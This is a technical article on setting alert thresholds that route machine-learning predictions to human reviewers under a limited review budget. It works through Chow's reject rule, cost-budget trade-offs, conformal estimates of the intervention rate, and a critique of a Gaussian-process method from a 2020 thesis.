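# Choosing an alert threshold for human review under a limited budget of interventions

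## What an alert threshold decides, and how a budget sets it

An alert threshold is the cutoff that separates the predictions an automated system acts on by itself from those it passes to a person. Organisations need one wherever a model makes more predictions than their staff can check. In customer support, a typical case, a classifier sorts each incoming message by what the customer wants and starts an automated process, but a human agent takes over if the classifier's confidence is too low. Sayin, Yang and colleagues, in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, describe this arrangement as the norm in the company deployments they have seen. They consider handing a customer to an agent less than ideal, but better than misreading the request and starting the wrong process. Fraud detection, medical triage and content moderation pose the same problem.

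An alert score is a number f(x) that the system assigns to each prediction, with higher scores for more suspect predictions. The score can be one minus the model's confidence, so that an answer with 70% confidence scores 0.30, but any number that tends to be higher for wrong predictions will work. When a score exceeds the threshold, written η, the system flags the prediction and passes it to a reviewer, who either decides the case in place of the model or checks the model's decision. Each flagged case that a reviewer handles is one intervention. Automated corrective steps also count as interventions. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses one rule to select language model answers both for human review before release and for a repair step that draws a fixed number of new solutions and takes a majority vote.

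The budget ρ is the largest share of predictions that the system may flag, or the equivalent number of reviews per day or month. The intervention rate is the share it actually flags, which may be higher or lower than ρ. Loss measures how bad a wrong prediction is, and each error counts as 1 unless some errors are worse than others. Loss reduction is the share of the model's total loss that review removes. The simplest calculation adds the perfect-reviewer assumption, which is that reviewers decide every flagged case correctly. In practice, reviewers make mistakes and cases wait in a queue, and this calculation accounts for neither.

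### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong. The predictions are sorted by alert score, most suspect first, and split into ten bands of 100. From top to bottom, the bands contain 40, 22, 13, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 errors. Reviewers start at the top and work down.

| Bands reviewed | Share of predictions flagged | Errors in the last band reviewed | Errors caught per review in that band | Loss reduction | Errors left | Error rate among unreviewed predictions |
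|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | – | 0% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 40 | 0.40 | 40% | 60 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 22 | 0.22 | 62% | 38 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 30% | 13 | 0.13 | 75% | 25 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 40% | 9 | 0.09 | 84% | 16 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 50% | 6 | 0.06 | 90% | 10 | 2.0% |
| 6 | 60% | 4 | 0.04 | 94% | 6 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 70% | 3 | 0.03 | 97% | 3 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 0.02 | 99% | 1 | 0.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | 100% | 0 | 0.0% |
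| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0.00 | 100% | 0 | none left |

With a budget of 20%, a perfect reviewer removes 62% of the loss. Reviewing 200 cases picked at random would remove 20% on average, so the ranking removes about three times as much loss in the same working hours. Even so, 138 of the 200 reviews go to predictions that were already correct.

Returns diminish quickly. The first 100 reviews catch 40 errors and the second 100 catch 22, while the last 500 together catch 10. Doubling the budget from 20% to 40% adds 22 percentage points of loss reduction, and doubling it again to 80% adds 15. This happens whenever the score ranks cases well, because the cases most likely to be errors are reviewed first.

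### A fixed threshold or the top k cases

A team with a budget of 20% can flag every case whose score exceeds a fixed threshold η, or it can wait until a batch is complete and flag the k cases with the highest scores, here k = 200. If η is at the boundary between the second and third bands, both rules flag the same 200 cases in this batch. They give different results when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the next batch of 1,000 is harder, with 200 cases in the score range of the old first band and 200 in the range of the old second band, and the error rate within each range stays the same. The fixed threshold now flags 400 cases, an intervention rate of 40% against a budget of 20%, and catches 80 + 44 = 124 errors if the staff can keep up. The top-k rule still flags 200 cases. It catches the 80 errors in the highest range but misses the 44 in the next range, which reviewers would have caught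 in the previous batch.

*Auditing the Judge* sets out the top-k rule in detail. Its score runs the opposite way, with low values for suspect answers, so the deployer picks the M lowest-scoring of N answers. M has to be a whole number, so the realised share M/N can differ a little from the nominal budget. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so doubling every score, or applying any other strictly increasing transformation, doesn't change the selection. The score therefore need not be calibrated. (A calibrated confidence score matches observed frequency, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.) A fixed threshold, however, depends on the scores' actual values. If a new version of the model produces slightly higher scores throughout, the old η sends reviewers too many answers, even though the ranking may be as good as before.

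The weakness of the top-k rule is that it needs the whole batch. If a case that arrives at nine in the morning cannot wait for those that arrive at noon, the system has to compare its score with a threshold η fixed in advance. The usual method is to choose η so that a share ρ of past scores lies above it, and then check whether the intervention rate stays near ρ.

Ties also need a rule. If several cases share the score at the cutoff, *Auditing the Judge* fills the remaining places at random and averages its reported results over that random choice. Ties can be very common when a score has few values. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), on evaluation by language models, compares ways of ranking 26,710 judgments for review, with a reference budget of 2,222 judgments (8.32%). Some of its rankings use only two priority values, one for judgments inside a "doubtful region" and one for those outside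 it. While the budget is smaller than the doubtful region, reviewers see a random sample from that region, and the expected number of errors caught rises linearly with the budget. The paper warns against treating results at different budgets in this range as separate confirmations of the method, since they all follow from the random sampling. Such a coarse score can also catch fewer errors on a small budget. If the score in the ten-band example could only separate the top 200 cases from the rest, 100 reviews would catch 31 errors on average, compared with 40 using the finer score.

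### Putting a price on errors and reviews

The table leaves open where to stop. The oldest answer comes from machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, gave the machine an extra option besides naming a character: it could reject, that is, withhold its decision. He assigned a cost to every outcome, with errors dearest, rejections cheaper and correct readings cheapest, and had the machine take whichever action had the lowest expected cost. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, put the rule in the form that now carries his name. The machine computes the probability of each class given what it has observed, and rejects when the largest of these probabilities is less than 1 − t, where

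t = (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading).

Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted both papers.

The rule simplifies when a correct prediction has a loss of 0 and an error has a loss of 1. Then t is the loss from one review, measured in errors. The model's probability of error is one minus its largest predicted probability. This is also the expected loss from acting on the prediction, while sending the case to a perfect reviewer has a loss of t. The system should therefore flag a case exactly when its probability of error exceeds t.

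Suppose a review costs 5 euros and an error costs 50, so a review costs as much as 0.10 errors. In the ten-band example, reviewing the third band removes 0.13 errors per review, but the fourth removes only 0.09, so review stops after three bands. The total cost, measured in errors, is the number of errors left plus 0.10 times the number of reviews. It is 100 with no review, 70 after one band, 58 after two, a minimum of 55 after three, 56 after four, 60 after five and 100 again after all ten. The total changes fairly little near its minimum, so a modest mistake about the relative cost of a review adds little to it here.

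*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a more general version for the fields of a scanned document. If q is the probability that a field is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and r the chance that an error remains after review, then review pays only when

q < 1 − r − c/L.

If the reviewer is perfect, r is zero and this reduces to Chow's rule with t = c/L. Because the threshold depends on this ratio, one confidence threshold rarely suits every field. If an error in some field cost 500 euros instead of 50, a review would cost only as much as 0.01 errors. Review would then be worthwhile through the eighth band of the example and break even in the ninth.

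These costs depend on how an organisation uses the predictions, so they cannot be determined from the model alone, as Sayin and colleagues stress. Because the costs can be hard to estimate, people are tempted to compare models by accuracy instead. Sayin and colleagues argue that choosing by accuracy still assumes a relative cost of errors, because it amounts to setting that cost to zero, and that it can lead a company to pick a model that leaves it worse off.

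Chow's rule also requires correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Fixing the number of reviews, and the price this implies

Many teams know how many reviewers they have but not what an error costs. Chow also treated this case in 1957, proving that for a given rejection rate, the rule with the fewest errors is again a cutoff on the largest class probability, set to produce that rejection rate. Suppose a reviewer checks a case with a 5% chance of error while a case with a 30% chance goes unchecked. Swapping them keeps the workload the same and removes an expected 0.25 errors. The selection is as good as it can be when no such swap remains, which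 means the reviewers have the cases with the highest probabilities of error.

Since a price and a budget both produce a cutoff on the same ranking, each budget corresponds to a price. Let C(ρ) be the expected number of errors caught, per prediction made, when people review the most suspect share ρ. If each review costs λ errors, the net gain is C(ρ) − λρ. Extending review by a sliver adds C′(ρ), the slope of the curve, and costs λ, so it pays to continue for as long as the slope exceeds λ. The best stopping point is where

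C′(ρ) = λ.

The slope at ρ, C′(ρ), is the probability of error for the case at the threshold. A team with a review budget of ρ therefore reviews the same cases as a team with no budget limit that counts each review as equivalent to C′(ρ) errors. In 1970, Chow stated the equivalent result that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections is −t, where t is the rejection threshold.

With bands, the slope changes in steps, so a budget is consistent with a range of review costs. In the example, a budget of 20% stops after the second band, where reviews prevent 0.22 errors each. Reviews in the third band would prevent 0.13 each. If an error costs 50 euros, stopping there makes sense when a review costs between 6.50 and 11 euros. At a higher cost the team would do better to stop sooner, and at a lower cost to continue into the third band. If a review actually costs 5 euros, the budget is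 too small, because another 100 reviews would cost 500 euros and prevent 13 errors, worth 650 euros.

With a budget of 40% and a price of 0.10, however, the team should stop at 30% and leave the remaining capacity idle, because the fourth band would cost 500 euros to review and save only 450. The budget does not limit the number of reviews in that case, so the price cannot be inferred from it. But if reviewers draw a salary whether or not they have cases to check, the cost of one more review may be close to zero until the capacity runs out, so it makes sense to use all of it.

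A fixed threshold and a top-k rule respond differently to the harder batch, which has twice as many cases in the two highest score ranges. The top-k rule stops after the range with an error rate of 0.40 and leaves the range with 0.22 unreviewed. This implies that the minimum error rate that justifies a review has risen to between 0.22 and 0.40. With a fixed threshold, that minimum stays the same and the number of reviews doubles. A manager who insists on a constant number of reviews accepts, usually without noticing, that the minimum may change from one batch to the next.

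### Fixing the error rate among unreviewed cases

Sometimes an organisation has an obligation to its customers or its regulator to limit errors in the decisions that no person reviews. It then fixes the error rate among those cases and accepts the resulting review workload. Selective prediction, in which a model may abstain, has standard terms for these quantities. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, defines coverage as the share of cases on which the model commits to a prediction, and selective risk as the expected loss among them. A risk–coverage curve plots one against the other. Here, coverage is one minus the intervention rate, and selective risk is the last column of the ten-band table.

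Counting in whole bands, a tolerated error rate of 5% requires 200 reviews, which leave 38 errors among the other 800 predictions, or 4.75%. A rate of 3% requires 400 reviews, and 1% requires 700. Going from 1% to zero takes another 200 reviews to find 3 errors. In 1957, Chow considered a system without errors, which accepts a character only if no other character could have produced the same signal and rejects everything else.

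The tolerated error rate is an average over all unreviewed cases, most of which are much safer than the one at the threshold. In the example, a team that wants at most 5% errors among unreviewed cases can therefore meet that target with a threshold well above 0.05 and 200 reviews. If it used 5% as the threshold instead, it would review five bands, or 500 cases, and leave an error rate of 2.0%. Chow's result that t is an upper bound on the error rate reflects the same gap, although he divided errors by all patterns, including rejected ones. By that definition, the 38 errors left after 200 reviews give a rate of 3.8%.

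A stricter threshold lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* points out that the error rate among accepted cases may not fall as well unless confidence and loss are related in the right way. Suppose a faulty score put the band with 4 errors at the top of the review list. Reviewing that band would leave 96 errors among 900 predictions, raising the error rate among unreviewed cases from 10.0% to 10.7%. A team searching for a threshold that meets a target error rate should therefore check the rate across the full range of thresholds, since it may not fall steadily as the threshold gets stricter.

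The error rate among unreviewed cases is hard to measure because nobody has checked them. Chow showed that if the class probabilities are correct, the share of cases rejected at each threshold determines the error rate, through the integral E(t) = −∫ t dR(t), taken from 0 up to the chosen threshold. In the example, an analyst who knew that the seven unreviewed bands had error probabilities of 0.09, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 could add these and multiply by 100 to get the 25 remaining errors, without reviewing any of the cases. Chow also proposed using the formula to check the designer's assumptions, which need revision if the error curve computed from them differs from the observed one.

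### Budgets that match no price

Whether a budget has a matching price depends on the shape of the curve of errors caught. In the ten-band example, each band yields less than the one before, so the curve is concave, meaning that it rises less steeply with each band. Suppose instead that the score ranks the second and third bands in the wrong order, so that the yields are 40, 13, 22, 9 and so on. A budget of 20% then catches 53 errors. A price that stopped review at the same point would have to be below 0.13 to justify reviewing the second band and above 0.22 to rule out the third, so no price matches this budget. The second and third bands have an average yield of 0.175. At prices between 0.175 and 0.40, it is best to stop after one band, and at prices between 0.09 and 0.175, it is best to stop after three.

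A team in this position can catch more errors than it would with the bare threshold. It could flag 10% of cases in half of its batches and 30% in the other half, which averages 20% and catches (40 + 75)/2 = 57.5 errors per batch. It could do better still by correcting the ranking. If past reviews show that the third band holds more errors than the second, reviewers can take the first and third bands and skip the second, which brings the catch back to 62 errors per batch. This requires enough reviewed cases from each band to know that the dip isn't an accident of one sample.

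Chow's curves never have this defect, because he ranked cases by their true probability of error, and no band can then have a higher error rate than the one before it. But the curves can contain straight stretches. In one of his examples, two equally common classes overlap on part of a line. The overlap contains 3/8 of all patterns, and each has a one-third chance of error. A plain threshold rejects either all of these patterns, which gives an error rate of 0 with 37.5% rejected, or none of them, which gives an error rate of 12.5% with nothing rejected. The system can use a budget of 20% in full only by rejecting some of the tied patterns at random. The matching price exists in this case and is one third for every budget between 0 and 37.5%.

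### Two thresholds for a yes-or-no classifier

When the model answers yes or no, the alert threshold usually appears as a pair. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Murić and Minton, 2026) starts from a calibrated probability p that the answer is yes. The system answers no if p is below a lower threshold and yes if p reaches an upper one. Cases in between go to a reviewer, who is assumed to be perfect. Without review, the system would pick the likelier answer and be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), so a review reduces the chance of error by that amount. The reduction is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. To maximize accuracy, a limited budget should therefore go to the cases with p closest to 0.5, whatever the distribution of scores. This makes the pair equivalent to a single threshold on the alert score f(x) =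 min(p, 1 − p). If that threshold is 0.10, people review the cases with p between 0.10 and 0.90.

The number of cases the machine rejects depends on how well the model separates the classes. Chow worked out the case of two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of the same width, where the machine rejects everything within a certain distance of the midpoint. Suppose it rejects cases whose chance of error exceeds 10%. If the curves' centres are two standard deviations apart, his formulas show that it rejects 52% of cases and its error rate falls from 15.9% to 1.8%. If they are four apart, it rejects 7% and its error rate falls from 2.3% to 0.5%.

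The symmetry around 0.5 disappears under other measures of success. Murić and Minton devote much of their analysis to F1, a score that combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of true yes cases that the system finds). F1 does not count correct no answers. The single cutoff that maximizes F1 is at or below 0.5 and depends on how common yes cases are. The region where review helps most shifts with that cutoff.

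As printed, their formal objective adds up only expected true positives, and every case at or above the lower threshold counts in full, whether a person or the machine decides it. A system that answered yes to everything would therefore maximise the sum without any reviews. A footnote gives the total number of correct decisions as an alternative objective, and the result about min(p, 1 − p) holds for that alternative.

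Murić and Minton simulated batches of 10,000 scores drawn from an equal mixture of Beta(2, 15) and Beta(15, 2), which has one peak near 0 and another near 1. They tried 30 values for each of the two thresholds, giving 900 pairs, and repeated every run 100 times. With at most 20% of decisions under review, the best pair reached an F1 of about 0.93. More review raised F1 further, but with diminishing gains. Precision rose steeply with the first few reviews and then levelled off, while recall rose more slowly.

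We can restate this as a reduction in loss, calculated directly from the two Beta distributions. Without review, about 12% of the decisions are wrong. Reviewing the 20% of cases nearest to 0.5 removes about 40% of those errors, and reviewing the next 20% removes about 25% more. Returns diminish here too, but more slowly than in the ten-band example, where the first 20% removes 62%. How quickly they diminish depends on the score distribution, so each team has to measure this for its own scores.

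Murić and Minton also compared lopsided mixtures of scores, and report that strong performance takes little review when most scores are near 1 and considerably more when most are near 0. They attribute the difference to less confident predictions in the latter case. This explanation is doubtful, because with the weights they mention, 0.7 and 0.3, the two mixtures are mirror images, with equally confident predictions and the same error rate. Before any review, about 12% of decisions are wrong in both, yet F1 is roughly 0.91 when most scores are near 1 and 0.82 when most are near 0. F1 differs because it doesn't count correct negatives, which are much more common in the second mixture. If performance were measured by accuracy, both would need the same amount of review.

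Finally, Murić and Minton applied the procedure to their own system for entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same person or thing. Most of the system's scores lie very close to 0 or 1. Expected F1 exceeded 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs under review and approached 0.99 with fewer than 5%. They had no true labels for these pairs, so they computed the figures from the model's own probabilities, assuming those probabilities were calibrated. An overconfident model would produce equally good figures but make more mistakes. They therefore present the exercise as a demonstration that the procedure runs on real scores, and advise practitioners to check calibration before choosing thresholds.

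## Flagging cases that resemble past errors: a threshold tuned to a budget

An alert score based on a model's own confidence misses the errors that the model makes confidently. *Synergistic Human-Machine Prediction*, a master's thesis by Claros Olivares (University of Delaware, 2020), describes a method for catching those errors. It records the cases the model got wrong, gives high scores to new cases that resemble them, and sets the threshold so that reviewers receive about as many cases as the budget allows.

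### Errors far from the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that get different answers. Near it, a small change in the input would change the answer, and confidence is usually low. Two common alert scores pick out these cases. Margin distance is a case's distance from the boundary, so reviewers take the smallest values first. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no classifier, entropy ranks cases in the same order as min(p, 1 − p), the score that follows from Murić and Minton's analysis.

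Some errors lie far from any boundary. Claros Olivares constructs an example in which the classifier can only cut a line at a single point and assign one class to each side. The best cut gets 95% of cases right, and the other 5% sit together in a small region that no single cut can separate. These errors would recur in the same place however much data the classifier had, though someone who saw only the accuracy might mistake them for noise.

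A second example uses 1,000 points scattered over a square. Inside a circle, 90% of the points belong to one class, and outside it 90% belong to the other. A random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees, reproduces the circle well but leaves small patches of wrong answers some distance from its edge. The forest is confident in those patches, so ranking points by entropy gives them low priority.

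The method assumes that errors recur in the same regions of the input space and that the mix of cases stays the same from training through to use.

### From past losses to an alert score

The thesis states the task as a constrained minimisation. Let L be the loss from the model's prediction on a case X. The aim is to choose a score f and a threshold η that

minimise E[L · 1{f(X) ≤ η}] subject to P(f(X) > η) ≤ ρ,

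where 1{·} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first expression is the expected loss on unflagged cases, and the second caps the share of flagged cases at the budget. Reviewers are perfect, so flagged cases cost nothing. Since the model's total loss is fixed, minimising the unflagged loss is the same as maximising the flagged loss. (Like Chow, Claros Olivares pairs each budget with a price, here the expected loss from a reviewer's decision.)

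The procedure starts with a fixed, trained model. An analyst runs it on the training data and records the loss ψ for each case. If the model predicts a class, the loss is 1 when the class is wrong and 0 when it is right. If the model predicts a number, the loss is the absolute error. The thesis then uses a Gaussian process to estimate the loss at points between these cases.

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from its values at some known points. It treats the function's values at any set of points as a draw from a joint bell-curve distribution, in which points close together tend to have similar values. A formula called the kernel defines how quickly this similarity fades with distance. For classification the thesis uses

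κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖ / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart. Let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of training cases, and k the list of kernel values between a new case and each training case. The estimated loss for the new case and the variance of that estimate are

μ = kᵀK⁻¹ψ and Σ = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k.

The estimate is a weighted sum of past losses, with the most weight usually on the nearest cases. The variance depends only on where the training cases lie. It is near zero beside a known case and near 1 in territory that the training data never covered. The alert score adds the two, with a multiplier γ on the uncertainty:

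f(x) = μ + γ√Σ.

Raising γ shifts the budget from cases that resemble past errors to cases unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the only past case is an error, with a loss of 1. A new case with a kernel value of 0.9 to that error has μ = 0.9 and √Σ = √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44. Another, with a kernel value of 0.1, has μ = 0.1 and √Σ = 0.99. If γ is 0, their scores are 0.90 and 0.10, so the case that resembles the error comes first. If γ is 3, the scores are 2.21 and 3.08, so the unfamiliar case comes first. The order changes at a γ of about 1.4.

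The threshold η comes from a separate validation set of n cases with known answers. The analyst rounds ρn down to a whole number B and sets η to the B-th highest validation score. With 1,000 validation cases and a budget of 5%, this is the 50th highest score. The thesis tries 30 values of γ between 0 and 3 and is meant to keep the one whose flagged cases have the highest total validation loss.

The thesis contains a slip in its account of loss reduction, which is the flagged loss divided by the total loss. If the model makes 10 errors and 4 of them are among the flagged cases, the loss reduction is 40%. The thesis defines a vector u that is 1 for flagged cases, but its formula subtracts the flagged loss from the total before dividing, which in this example gives 60%, the share of the loss that remains. The printed algorithm also keeps the γ with the smallest flagged loss. Both would be correct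 if u marked the unflagged cases. The slip appears to affect only the write-up, because the reported reductions rise with the budget, whereas the remaining share would fall.

A more serious weakness is that the Gaussian process learns from losses on the model's training data. Many modern models fit their training data almost perfectly, as the thesis points out, so they leave few errors to learn from even if they make many on new cases. Losses on cases the model did not train on would be a better guide.

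The user also has to decide what "resemble" means. The simplest measure is the distance between raw inputs, such as the pixels of two images. Other measures add the model's outputs, or replace the raw inputs with the internal features a neural network computes before its answer. Another compresses inputs and outputs into fewer dimensions. The German Credit data mix categories and numbers, and the kernels Claros Olivares chose handle raw categories badly, so he uses the network's internal features instead, with or without its outputs.

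### Results with 15% of predictions under review

Claros Olivares tested the method on nine datasets. Seven are classification tasks, from Social Network Ads, with 400 cases, to Fashion MNIST, with 60,000 small pictures of clothing. The other two are regression tasks, predicting wine quality and house prices. For each dataset he ran five folds, each with its own training, validation and test cases, and tried budgets of 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%.

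The table gives results for a 15% budget on the test cases, apparently as medians over the folds. Reviewing 15% of cases at random would remove 15% of the loss on average.

| Dataset | What the Gaussian process used | Loss reduction, new score | Loss reduction, model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | raw inputs | 40.3% | 57.3% (entropy) |
| Fashion MNIST | raw inputs and outputs | 57.4% | 53.0% (entropy) |
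| Fashion MNIST | internal features and outputs | 61.7% | 59.6% (entropy) |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | internal features and outputs | 27.7% | 25.0% (entropy) |
| IMDB (film reviews) | internal features and outputs | 39.4% | 39.3% (entropy) |
| German Credit | internal features and outputs | 27.3% | 31.1% (entropy) |
| German Credit | internal features and outputs | 26.7% | 19.2% (margin) |
| PhysioNet (deaths in intensive care) | raw inputs | 41.7% | 45.8% (entropy) |
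| PhysioNet (deaths in intensive care) | raw inputs | 48.6% | 40.7% (margin) |

The new score beats random selection in every row, but its results against the model's own confidence are mixed. On Fashion MNIST with raw inputs, it does much worse than entropy, probably because two pictures of the same kind of shirt can differ in most of their pixels. With the outputs added, it beats entropy by 4.4 points. Part of this turnaround comes from a drop of about the same size in entropy's own result, from 57.3% to 53.0%, although neither the dataset nor the definition of entropy changed between the two comparisons.

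The two PhysioNet rows with different baselines come from networks with the same hidden layers but different training objectives. One network outputs a probability, which is used to calculate entropy, and the other outputs a signed distance from the decision boundary. Margin distance removes 40.7% of the loss and entropy removes 45.8%. The new score removes about 8 points more than margin distance but about 4 points less than entropy. When the Gaussian process also received the outputs, it matched margin distance at 40.7% and still did worse than entropy. The German Credit rows show a similar split. A team whose model already ranks its errors well therefore has less to gain from a second score.

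The model's error rate limits the share of errors that review can remove, so results from different datasets should be compared with care. Even with a perfect ranking, reviewing 15% of predictions can remove at most half of the errors if 30% of predictions are wrong, but could remove all of them if 10% are wrong. Results of 28% on CIFAR10 and 62% on Fashion MNIST therefore don't show that the score ranks cases twice as well on Fashion MNIST.

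Small test sets make the results very noisy. In Social Network Ads, one error often accounts for around a tenth of all the loss in a test fold. With raw inputs and a 15% budget, the new score removed 53.9% of the loss on one model, compared with 25.0% for margin distance. On another model it removed 25.0%, compared with 55.6% for entropy. The validation results were also too optimistic. On this second model, the new score removed 55.6% of the loss on the validation cases but only 25.0% on the test cases.

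### Dropping the folds that failed

The published figures leave out some of the folds. In each fold, Claros Olivares used a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two groups by the rank order of their values, to check whether the score picked validation cases better than chance. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the score were no better than a random pick. If the median of the five p-values was below 0.05, he kept the experiment but dropped any fold with a p-value above 0.05. Otherwise he dropped the whole experiment. The median can be below 0.05 only if at least three of the five p-values are, so each figure uses three to five folds.

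This rule can make a score look more dependable than it is. Suppose a score removes 50%, 45%, 40%, 20% and 15% of the loss in five folds, and the last two fail the test. The mean over the remaining three is 45%, but the mean over all five is 34%. For a team that installs the score only if it passes the same test, 45% would be a fair forecast, but a team that installs it regardless should expect something closer to 34%.

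The rule also changes the baseline, since the thesis compares the two scores on the folds that remain. On the second Social Network Ads model, entropy removes 55.6% of the loss in the comparison with raw inputs but 25.0% in the comparison with outputs added, most likely because different folds remained. Several experiments drop out entirely at budgets of 1% and 5%, though none do at 15%. Reviewers see so few cases at the two smaller budgets that chance is hard to rule out, so the evidence is weakest for teams with very small budgets.

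### Does the method find confident errors?

The most direct evidence is the eight Fashion MNIST images that Claros Olivares's score ranked highest. The model misclassified some of these with low entropy, so ranking by entropy would have put them near the bottom of the review list. On CIFAR10, the top images follow entropy more closely. Eight images per dataset can show that such errors exist but not how common they are, and the thesis does not count the errors that one score flags and the other misses.

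The thesis measures overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of cases on both lists by the number on either. For Fashion MNIST with raw inputs and a budget of 1%, it reports an index of 0.98, but the two lists can't be nearly identical, because one removes 4.1% of the loss and the other 6.4%. Two 1% lists with no cases in common would produce 0.98 if the index were calculated from the unflagged cases by mistake. If all the entropy comparisons contain this mistake, the index of 0.83 at a 15% budget means that the two lists shared a little under half of their cases. The thesis's conclusion that the score picks much the same cases as entropy would then be wrong.

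Better evidence for the general idea comes from a related method, RED, which Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020) describe in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*. RED also trains a Gaussian process on a classifier's right and wrong answers, using both the classifier's inputs and its outputs, but it starts from the model's confidence (its highest class probability) and learns a correction. For a training example that the model classified with 90% confidence, the correction is +0.1 if the model was right and −0.9 if it was wrong. The new score is the confidence plus the estimated correction, and a low score marks a suspect prediction.

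The two designs treat unfamiliar cases differently. When a case is far from all past cases, the correction in RED shrinks towards zero and leaves the original confidence in place. In the Delaware score, the estimated loss itself shrinks to zero, with no original confidence to fall back on. If γ is also zero, an unfamiliar case therefore goes to the bottom of the review list even when the model's confidence is low.

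Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with other scores on 125 small datasets, with ten runs on each. Their main measure, average precision, is higher when a score ranks errors nearer the top of the list. RED was significantly better than entropy on 74 datasets, did not differ significantly on 47, and was worse on one. It was better than the plain highest probability on 87 datasets and never worse. The gains on image classifiers were modest. On CIFAR-10, average precision rose from 47.1% to 49.9% for one network and from 48.8% to 52.5% for another. Because average precision covers all possible thresholds, these figures don't give the loss reduction for any particular budget.

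Qiu and Miikkulainen also mixed random noise into the test data. The variance from the Gaussian process identified the noise better than the model's confidence did on 101 of the 125 datasets. This supports using the uncertainty term to send unfamiliar cases to a person, although random noise is easier to detect than an unusual customer or patient. RED also needs past errors, and Qiu and Miikkulainen note that it cannot work if the classifier made none in training or validation. They add the validation cases to RED's training data, which partly addresses the shortage of training errors.

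### Why the intervention rate misses the budget

A threshold at the B-th highest of n validation scores flags almost exactly a share ρ of those cases. The share of future cases above it will differ, because the validation cases are a sample. The size of the difference follows from a standard result about ranked samples, which requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

Replace each validation score by the share of all future cases that score higher. If the scores have no ties, and validation and future cases are independent draws from the same population, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. The B-th highest score then corresponds to the B-th smallest of n such numbers, which has a Beta distribution. The true intervention rate R therefore follows

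R ~ Beta(B, n − B + 1),

with mean B/(n + 1) and variance close to ρ(1 − ρ)/(n + 2).

Split conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers with a stated probability of containing the right one, relies on the same mathematics. It also takes its cutoff from a ranked list of past scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the matching variance formula and uses it to explain why a larger sample is better even though the average rate is right at any sample size.

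For a budget of 5%, the spread is as follows.

| Validation cases | B | Standard deviation of the true rate | Range that contains it nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 2.4 points | 1.7% to 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

The thesis's datasets cover about this range, since a fifth of Social Network Ads is 80 cases and a fifth of CIFAR10 is 10,000. With 80 validation cases, a team that planned for 50 reviews a day could easily get 20 or 90. With 80 cases and a budget of 1%, B would be 0.8, which rounds down to zero and leaves no threshold.

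As a rule of thumb, the relative error in the workload is about 1/√B. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes. With that many cases and a budget of 5%, B is 50 and the error in the number of reviews is about 14%, which most teams could handle. At a budget of 1%, B is only 10 and the error is nearly a third.

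If the budget is a hard limit, the threshold needs a margin of safety. With 80 validation cases and a threshold at the fourth-highest score, there is a 43% chance that the true flag rate exceeds 5%. To keep that chance below one in twenty, the team would have to use the single highest score. With 1,000 cases, it could use the 39th-highest score instead of the 50th, which would flag about 3.9% of cases on average rather than 5%.

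The rate observed in any one batch varies more than the true rate, because the batch is a sample too. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the observed share then follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which combines both sources of chance. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution for a finite batch and shows that, for a given batch size, it depends only on the target rate and the size of the calibration sample. For a batch of m cases, the variance is

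r(1 − r)(n + m + 1) / (m(n + 2)), where r = B/(n + 1).

With 80 validation cases, 80 test cases and a 5% budget, the standard deviation of the intervention rate is 3.4 points. This agrees well with Claros Olivares's results. With raw inputs on the first Social Network Ads model, the median intervention rate was 2%, and the middle half of the folds ranged from 2% to 6%. On Fashion MNIST, the rate was 5% in nearly every fold.

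Chance does not explain every miss. On the wine data, a linear model with a 10% budget had a median rate of 14%. The thesis lists 4,898 wines. If a fifth of them were used for validation and another fifth for testing, the standard deviation would be about 1.4 points, which would put the typical fold about three standard deviations over budget. Differences between the validation and test cases could produce this gap. Reusing the validation cases to choose γ also breaks the conditions for an exact Beta distribution, although the effect is probably small. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) measures departures from independent, identically distributed data by how far the realised rates differ from the Beta distribution. A team can do a simple version of this by using the table to check whether its misses are larger than chance would explain.

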